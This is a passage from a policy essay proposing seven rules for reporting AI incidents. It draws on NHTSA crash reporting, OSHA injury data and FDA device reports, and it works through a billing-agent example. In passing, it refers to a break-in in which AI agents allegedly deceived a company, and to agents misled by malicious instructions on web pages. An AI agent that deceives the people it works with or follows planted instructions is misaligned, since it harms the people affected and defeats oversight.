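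*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, 2025) examines reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and argues that a system's design should follow from its purpose. A system for learning from near misses may need to protect the people who report them, while one for holding companies to account needs the companies' names. SB 53 and the RAISE Act keep reports confidential, but the reports they collect are mostly about disasters, for which the public has the strongest claim to know who was responsible.

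*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, focuses on the evidence needed to explain an incident. An agent might cause harm because of its training, because someone planted a malicious instruction on a web page, or because it misunderstood its task. To determine which, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system, and details of the tools it could use. The paper recommends that developers keep this material and give it to investigators on request. California and New York do not require any of this material in an incident report.

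## Reporting rules for AI that the robot record supports

The gaps in the robot records suggest seven rules for reporting AI incidents. A rule close to the first has been tested in practice for five years on cars in the United States that drive themselves or help the driver. The others draw mainly on evidence from hospitals and factories. The draft wording is short, and legislators would have to adjust the dollar amounts and time limits.

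### Rule 1: Report the event first and investigate the cause later

> A company that develops or uses an AI system must report an event if the system made a decision, gave advice or took an action in the matter, and someone died, went to hospital for treatment, lost more than $10,000, or had a computer system accessed without permission. The company must report the event even if it doesn't think the AI system caused the harm. An unverified allegation of these facts is enough to require a report.

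This rule avoids disputes over what caused the harm. A surgeon who blames herself for a torn bowel may think there is nothing to report, and a company that thinks its AI system was probably not responsible for a death has no duty to report it under the EU's high-risk rules. It is much easier to establish that someone died or went to hospital than to establish why. The rule would also have covered the Hugging Face break-in without any argument about whether the agents had deceived OpenAI.

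It would not have covered the false tip in Philadelphia, because the tip hurt nobody and anyone could use the police form. Legislators could expand the list to include false statements to police, but the next incident may be a kind nobody has listed. The FDA's malfunction rule is more flexible, but it relies on the manufacturer to judge whether the malfunction would be likely to cause serious harm if it happened again.

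The hardest part is deciding when an AI system was involved. Many people use chatbots every day, so a rule that covered everyone who had recently used one would produce reports of many unrelated deaths. The draft covers only systems that decided, advised or acted "in the matter". If a man discusses suicide with a chatbot and then kills himself, the developer must report the death once it learns of it, but nobody has to report a death in a car crash because the victim had asked a chatbot for a recipe earlier that day. The rule reduces arguments about cause, but some cases will still be unclear.

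### How a similar rule works for car crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued its Standing General Order on crash reports in 2021. The order covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. It also covers "Level 2" driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver stays responsible.

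Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report a crash on a public road within five days if both of these conditions apply:

- The system was on at some point during the crash or the 30 seconds before it.
- The crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital for treatment, set off an airbag, or involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, a crash also counts if a vehicle needed towing.

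The company usually does not need to judge what caused a crash. Its five days start when it receives "notice", which can come from a lawsuit, a news story or a customer's complaint, even if the company has not verified it. The cause matters when the company's car touches nothing. For example, if a robotaxi brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide, the crash counts only if the robotaxi contributed or someone alleges that it did.

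NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency made its definition of a crash "both broad and objective" to limit subjective judgements by companies. The agency accepts unverified allegations because it wants reports while the evidence is fresh.

NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025:

| Situation | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a vulnerable road user involved | Report within 1 day, update within 10 | Report within 5 days |
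| Driver-assistance crash that only led to a tow | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Minor damage involving an automated driving system | Monthly report of every crash | Monthly report if damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or for certain types of crash |
| Company has no crashes to report | Monthly report confirming this | No report |
| Several companies know of the same crash | Each reports it | One reports it, unless another has different information |

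The longer deadline seems sensible. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026), the one-day limit forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while NHTSA often took several days to follow up.

Dropping the monthly "nothing to report" filing is harder to defend. A company hiding a crash previously had to file a false statement every month, but now it can file nothing. Ending duplicate reports reduced confusion, but it also removed a way to notice when one company failed to report a crash that another knew about.

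NHTSA expects the order to produce about 9,100 initial reports and about 450 updates a year, from around 110 companies. It says reports on driver assistance have informed numerous investigations. But it does not seem to have published an estimate of the share of reportable crashes that companies report, so nobody knows how many are missing.

### Late, missing and redacted crash reports

In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla because many of its reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes. Most had been due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Claims Journal reported that Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the fault. A month later, in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA listed more than 120 possibly late reports and asked about crashes that customers had described to Tesla but Tesla might never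 have reported. It is unclear whether the audit has ended.

Other companies may not learn of crashes at all. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's driver assistance. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when federal investigators contacted it a month later. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed the data collection to send crash information. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require companies to look for crashes if they are technically able to monitor their vehicles.

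Differences in data collection also make it hard to compare companies. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes because it learns of more of them. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) puts Tesla's share of driver-assistance reports at about 85%. Lambert believes that Tesla drivers also use such systems for more miles than other companies' drivers do, so the 85% doesn't show that Tesla's system is worse.

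The public can learn little from Tesla's reports. NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for three fields: the system's version, whether the car was operating in conditions the system was designed for, and the written description of the crash. These fields are among the most useful for working out what went wrong. Lambert found that Tesla withheld the description in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes where Teslas had been stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on, but Tesla redacted the reasons.

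The redactions stop other researchers from checking NHTSA's work, although the agency's own staff can still investigate because they can read the full reports. Journalists have had to match the remaining details, such as the city, vehicle and time, with news stories about fatal crashes. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, including four fatal ones that the public had never connected to the technology. By November, an investigation had identified three more fatal crashes (Hill and Parkinson, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*).

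The order also doesn't cover dangerous driving that does not end in a crash. In October, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) recorded a petition alleging, based on three social media videos, that Tesla robotaxis drive too fast near schools. Even if the allegation is true, Tesla had nothing to report under the order because the cars had not hit anything. NHTSA had declined in May to require near-miss reports, citing the burden on companies.

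The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, asked NHTSA to narrow the order by dropping driver assistance and covering only systems that were on within five seconds of a crash. NHTSA refused to drop driver assistance. It also kept the 30-second window, to allow for the time it takes to hand control back to a driver and for drivers' confusion about whether the system is on.

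### Rule 2: Check the reports against another source

Every year, the agency must compare the reports it has received with at least one source that the reporting companies do not control, such as insurance claims or court files. It must publish the share of reportable events that had been reported to it. It may also search companies' system logs.

Without such a check, an agency can't tell a safe company from one that doesn't report its incidents. In Michigan, hospital records revealed 791 amputations that employers had not reported. NHTSA already looks for unreported crashes in police reports, news stories and complaints, but this does not give the public an estimate of what fraction of crashes companies report.

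System logs would be a poor choice as the only second source. If one fault keeps an incident out of both a company's logs and its reports, the two will match, and reporting will look complete. Tesla's data collection fault could have had this effect. Insurance claims and court files avoid the problem, but they often don't record that a machine was involved.

The check need not be expensive. If the agency checked 400 AI incidents found in insurance claims and companies had reported half of them, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. In Ohio, 45% of the claims found by keyword involved robots. At that rate, staff would need to read about 890 claims to find 400 AI incidents. If three people read each claim for ten minutes, the work would take about 445 hours. Many of the incidents might be too minor to count, in which case staff would need to read more claims.

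Privacy is a more serious obstacle than cost because these files contain medical and financial details. The agency would need a legal right to see them, like Michigan's right to see its hospitals' reports of work injuries. It could search logs on a company's premises and take away only the records of incidents that match.

### Rule 3: Name the system and describe the human's part

> Each report must identify the AI system, its version and the model it runs on. It must state whether the system only gave advice, acted after a person approved, or acted alone. It must also state what each person involved saw and did.

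OSHA's forms have no field that identifies a robot, and in 55% of Ohio's robot claims, researchers couldn't tell whether the robot was in a cage. The AI incident laws in California and New York don't require the model's name or version. Reporting both would take a few minutes, since a company should know what software it is running.

People can still fill in a field wrongly. Companies sometimes misreported driver-assistance systems to NHTSA as automated driving systems, or the reverse, although the car industry has standard definitions of both. No scale for AI agents is as settled, so the draft offers three plain options. If an agent does all three things within one task, the report should describe the step that led directly to the harm.

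Companies may object that version names reveal trade secrets. The agency could assign each version a code and publish that instead. Readers could then see, for example, that 12 reports concerned the same version without learning its name. NHTSA similarly uses an identifier to show whether several incidents involved the same vehicle.

### Rule 4: File usage figures

> Each report must state how much the system version has been used. Every quarter, each company must also file the total use of each version, by country and degree of autonomy, even if it has no incidents to report.

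Without usage figures, a company with a widely used AI agent can look worse than a competitor whose agent has more reported incidents per task. With the quarterly filing, companies would also go back to stating when they have nothing to report.

NHTSA refuses to require carmakers to report mileage. It considers its order an early warning system, not a way to compare companies, and it can ask for mileage when it investigates. That would be reasonable if only the agency needed to use the data, but NHTSA publishes the reports, and readers will compare companies whether or not the comparison is valid. Even the carmakers' association complains that counts without mileage are of limited use.

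The main difficulty for AI is choosing a unit. A "task" might be a one-line answer or three days of programming, and a company could lower its rate by splitting long tasks into short ones. Requiring companies to report hours and users as well as tasks would make this harder. The agency could not detect underreporting from any of these figures, so it would still need rule 2.

### Rule 5: Publish one record for each event

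> The agency must publish one record for each event and link every report about the event to that record. A report that covers several events must say how many, and every published total must count them all. If a company withholds a detail, the agency must publish it after 90 days unless the agency agrees to keep it secret.

The FDA's database once showed about 1,400 alleged da Vinci injuries as a single report. Such summaries could make some companies look safer than their competitors. A consultant told KFF Health News that sales representatives could show doctors printouts of only the public reports. Medtronic had used exemptions for its staplers, while its main rival said it had not. After the exemption ended, Medtronic's public reports about staples rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018.

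NHTSA has to link reports of the same crash itself. It gives each crash an identifier so that readers can tell which reports describe the same one, but warns that the identifiers may be wrong if a report lacks the vehicle identification number.

Companies will say that descriptions contain trade secrets, and sometimes they will be right. Under NHTSA's order, the details stay secret until the agency's chief counsel makes a decision, and an agency with thousands of redacted descriptions may never review most of them. With the 90-day limit, a delay leads to publication instead. But the limit also forces the agency to spend time on every secrecy claim, and a company could overwhelm it with claims.

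### Rule 6: Set short deadlines and make silence expensive

A company must report what it knows within five days of learning of an event, and add what it has found out within 30 days. Every month, it must search its records for reportable events. The penalty for a late report grows each day and must be large enough that a company cannot expect to gain by not reporting.

A quick report lets investigators interview people while they still remember what happened and makes it more likely that the site is undisturbed, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General. A quick report of an AI incident also makes it more likely that the company still has the logs.

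The smallest penalty that removes the advantage of silence is:

minimum penalty = gain from silence ÷ chance of receiving the penalty

For the Michigan employers that kept quiet about amputations, this comes to about $17,300 on top of existing fines.

An AI company may have far more to lose by reporting. Suppose a report would cost it $20 million in sales, and it has a 10% chance of being caught if it doesn't report. The expected penalty would exceed the lost sales only if the fine were more than $200 million. California's maximum of $1 million would be too small even if the state caught every violation.

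NHTSA can seek up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. Penalties for one overdue report would take nearly 14 years to reach that limit, but penalties for 100 overdue reports would take only 50 days. Because the penalty grows each day, a company that discovers an old incident also has a reason to report it right away.

Large penalties could discourage companies from searching their records, because a company that never searches can truthfully say it knew of nothing. The monthly search is meant to prevent this. Consumer Reports' proposal for carmakers goes further, but an AI company with hundreds of millions of transcripts could not look closely at all of them within five days. Even a careful search can miss something, as Anthropic's first one did.

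### Rule 7: Use independent investigators and protect staff

> The agency must appoint investigators for every death and for other events that it selects. The reporting company may not employ or pay these investigators. The company must preserve the logs, the instructions given to the system and the version that was running. Anyone who works for the company may report to the agency in confidence, and the company may not punish them for it.

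OSHA has relied heavily on employers to investigate their own accidents. Between January 2015 and April 2017, employers conducted 14,834 investigations after reporting deaths and severe injuries, while OSHA conducted 10,475 inspections. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General estimated that in 87% of the employer investigations, OSHA either could not justify letting the employer investigate or closed the case without enough evidence that the hazard was gone. OSHA did not monitor any of these investigations for accuracy.

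An independent investigator can also find problems with the reporting itself. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, found the gap in Ford's data collection.

Finding enough investigators would be difficult. Many of the people best able to investigate an advanced AI model work for the companies that build these models, used to work for them, or would like to. The agency would have to pay well and bar investigators from cases involving their recent employers. Even then, investigators might be able to establish exactly what an agent did but not why.

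Protecting staff who report incidents takes few resources, but OSHA's experience suggests that a ban on reprisals may not be enough. Confidential reporting, which has worked well in aviation, seems more promising because the company may never learn who made the report.

### How strong the evidence is

Evidence that a gap exists doesn't prove that a rule would close it. The case for some of these rules is much stronger than for others:

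| Rule | Evidence of the gap | Evidence that the rule would help |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Observable trigger | Good | Partial. Car companies file thousands of reports, but nobody has compared this trigger with one based on cause |
| 2. Matching | Strong | Strong. Matching found hundreds of unreported amputations |
| 3. Required fields | Strong | Partial. The fields help with car crashes unless companies withhold them or fill them in wrongly |
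| 4. Usage figures | Strong | Follows from arithmetic, but only for comparing reported rates |
| 5. One public record | Strong | Strong. Reports that the FDA had kept from the public became visible |
| 6. Deadlines and penalties | Strong | Weak. The size of the penalty comes from a calculation, not an experiment |
| 7. Investigators and staff | Good | Weak. Aviation offers some support |

Rule 1 is not enough by itself. OSHA's trigger, like rule 1, does not require employers to determine cause, yet employers in Michigan and Massachusetts reported fewer than half of amputations. All of this evidence comes from machines other than AI systems, so applying even rules 2 and 5 to AI involves some inference.

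### One incident on two forms

Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent to deal with unpaid bills:

1. On Monday, the company installs version 4.2 of the agent. The new version does not open scanned attachments.
2. One customer's file contains a scanned doctor's letter saying that she needs an oxygen machine at home. Company policy forbids cutting off customers like her.
3. The agent puts her on a list of 212 customers to disconnect.
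4. An employee approves the whole list with one click.
5. On Wednesday her power goes off and the machine stops. She spends two nights in hospital.

The company has to report this under the seven rules because the agent made a decision in the case and the customer went to hospital. The company doesn't yet know about the problem with attachments.

The first question on the other form is whether the AI system caused the harm. The company can answer "no" in good faith, because an employee approved the disconnection, and it then has nothing to report. If it answers "yes", it gives the date and a short description.

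| Information | Form based on the seven rules | Form about cause, if the answer is "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Customer in hospital for two nights after losing power | Customer needed hospital treatment |
| System | Billing agent, version 4.2, and the model it runs on | "An AI system" |
| Autonomy | Acted after a person approved | Not requested |
| Human role | One employee approved 212 disconnections together; the screen did not show attachments | Not requested |
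| Use | 212 disconnections with version 4.2 | Not requested |
| Cause | Not yet known | The AI system |
| Update within 30 days | Version 4.2 skips attachments; three other customers on the list had similar letters but came to no harm | Not requested |

If a second electricity company reports a similar case with version 4.2, the agency can connect the two before anyone has established the cause, and warn every company that uses the agent. It could not do this from the other form, even if both companies had answered "yes".

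The longer form also has drawbacks. It might make the agent's supplier look responsible even though the electricity company chose to store important medical letters as scans. The usage figure is too small to give a reliable rate. There would still be no report from the two harmless weeks before another company's first injury, because rule 1 does not cover a customer who loses power but stays well.

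### The risk of too many reports

A broad trigger will bring in some trivial reports. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a report to NHTSA about a robotaxi that drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph. One rider said they had sought medical care. The report may be of little use on its own, but a series of similar ones could show that the software does not recognise potholes.

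NHTSA estimates that companies need about two hours for each report, which costs them about $2.4 million a year in total. Its own staff need about 15 minutes for three-quarters of the reports and two hours for the rest. That comes to 6,582 hours a year, the work of three or four people, and costs about $0.7 million.

The carmakers' association says NHTSA's estimate of 19,208 hours is too low, because companies must also check crashes that turn out not to be reportable. From 2018 to 2022, the companies sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 claims and notices of crashes a year under another rule. If each took half an hour to check, that would add 9,000 hours. The criticism is fair, but the total would still be small for an industry of this size.

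AI could produce many more reports than cars do. At NHTSA's average review time, 100,000 reports would cost the agency about $7.4 million a year. Two million reports, roughly what the FDA receives, would cost about $148 million and need about 700 full-time staff. A former FDA official told KFF Health News that staff found reading near-identical reports "mind-numbing", and reviewers of AI reports would probably have the same problem at that volume.

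An agency can prevent this without asking companies to judge the cause. It can raise the $10,000 threshold, as NHTSA did when it introduced a $1,000 threshold for minor crashes. It can also let companies report less serious events in a monthly summary, provided the summary is public and counts them accurately. A company might still hide a serious incident among thousands of minor ones, so the agency should sort reports by outcome and check a random sample of those labeled minor for errors.

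The risk of too many reports is therefore real but manageable. An agency can see which kinds of reports are useless and stop requiring them. Too few reports are harder to correct because the agency may not know what it is missing.

### Where AI differs from robots

A robot usually injures one person at a time, and the injury is visible. AI can harm many people slightly. If a billing system overcharges two million customers by $3 each, they lose $6 million, but no customer's loss reaches the threshold in rule 1. Legislators could add a second threshold for the total loss. That would not help when no single case looks wrong, as with a system that treats one ethnic group slightly worse than another, or when false information changes what people believe without any event to report. Regular testing would find these problems more reliably than incident reports.

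Software can also fail everywhere at once. Five days may then be too long, and a 24-hour deadline would make sense while the harm continues. Forty thousand failures after one update may have a single cause, so the public record should show both one fault and 40,000 events. Cars already have this problem to some extent, and NHTSA cited over-the-air updates as one reason for wanting monthly rather than quarterly reports.

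AI systems may keep much better records than robots do. A log can show every step an agent took, while Ohio's injury claims had one to three sentences. But logs can also contain conversations about a user's health, marriage or finances, and removing the user's name may not keep them anonymous. NHTSA deletes the day of each crash and part of the vehicle identification number, yet journalists still matched reports to particular deaths. Someone who confided in a chatbot could be identified in a similar way, so the public record should describe the conversation instead of quoting it.

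Some developers will have no logs because people download their models and run them on their own computers. These developers may hear of an incident only when someone complains. Makers of driver-assistance systems that collect little data are in a similar position. Reports on downloaded models would have to come mainly from the companies that use them and from the public.

Finally, a detailed report about an AI break-in can help an attacker in a way that a report about a damaged da Vinci instrument rarely could. The agency should be able to withhold the method, though not the developer's name, until the affected companies have fixed the weakness.
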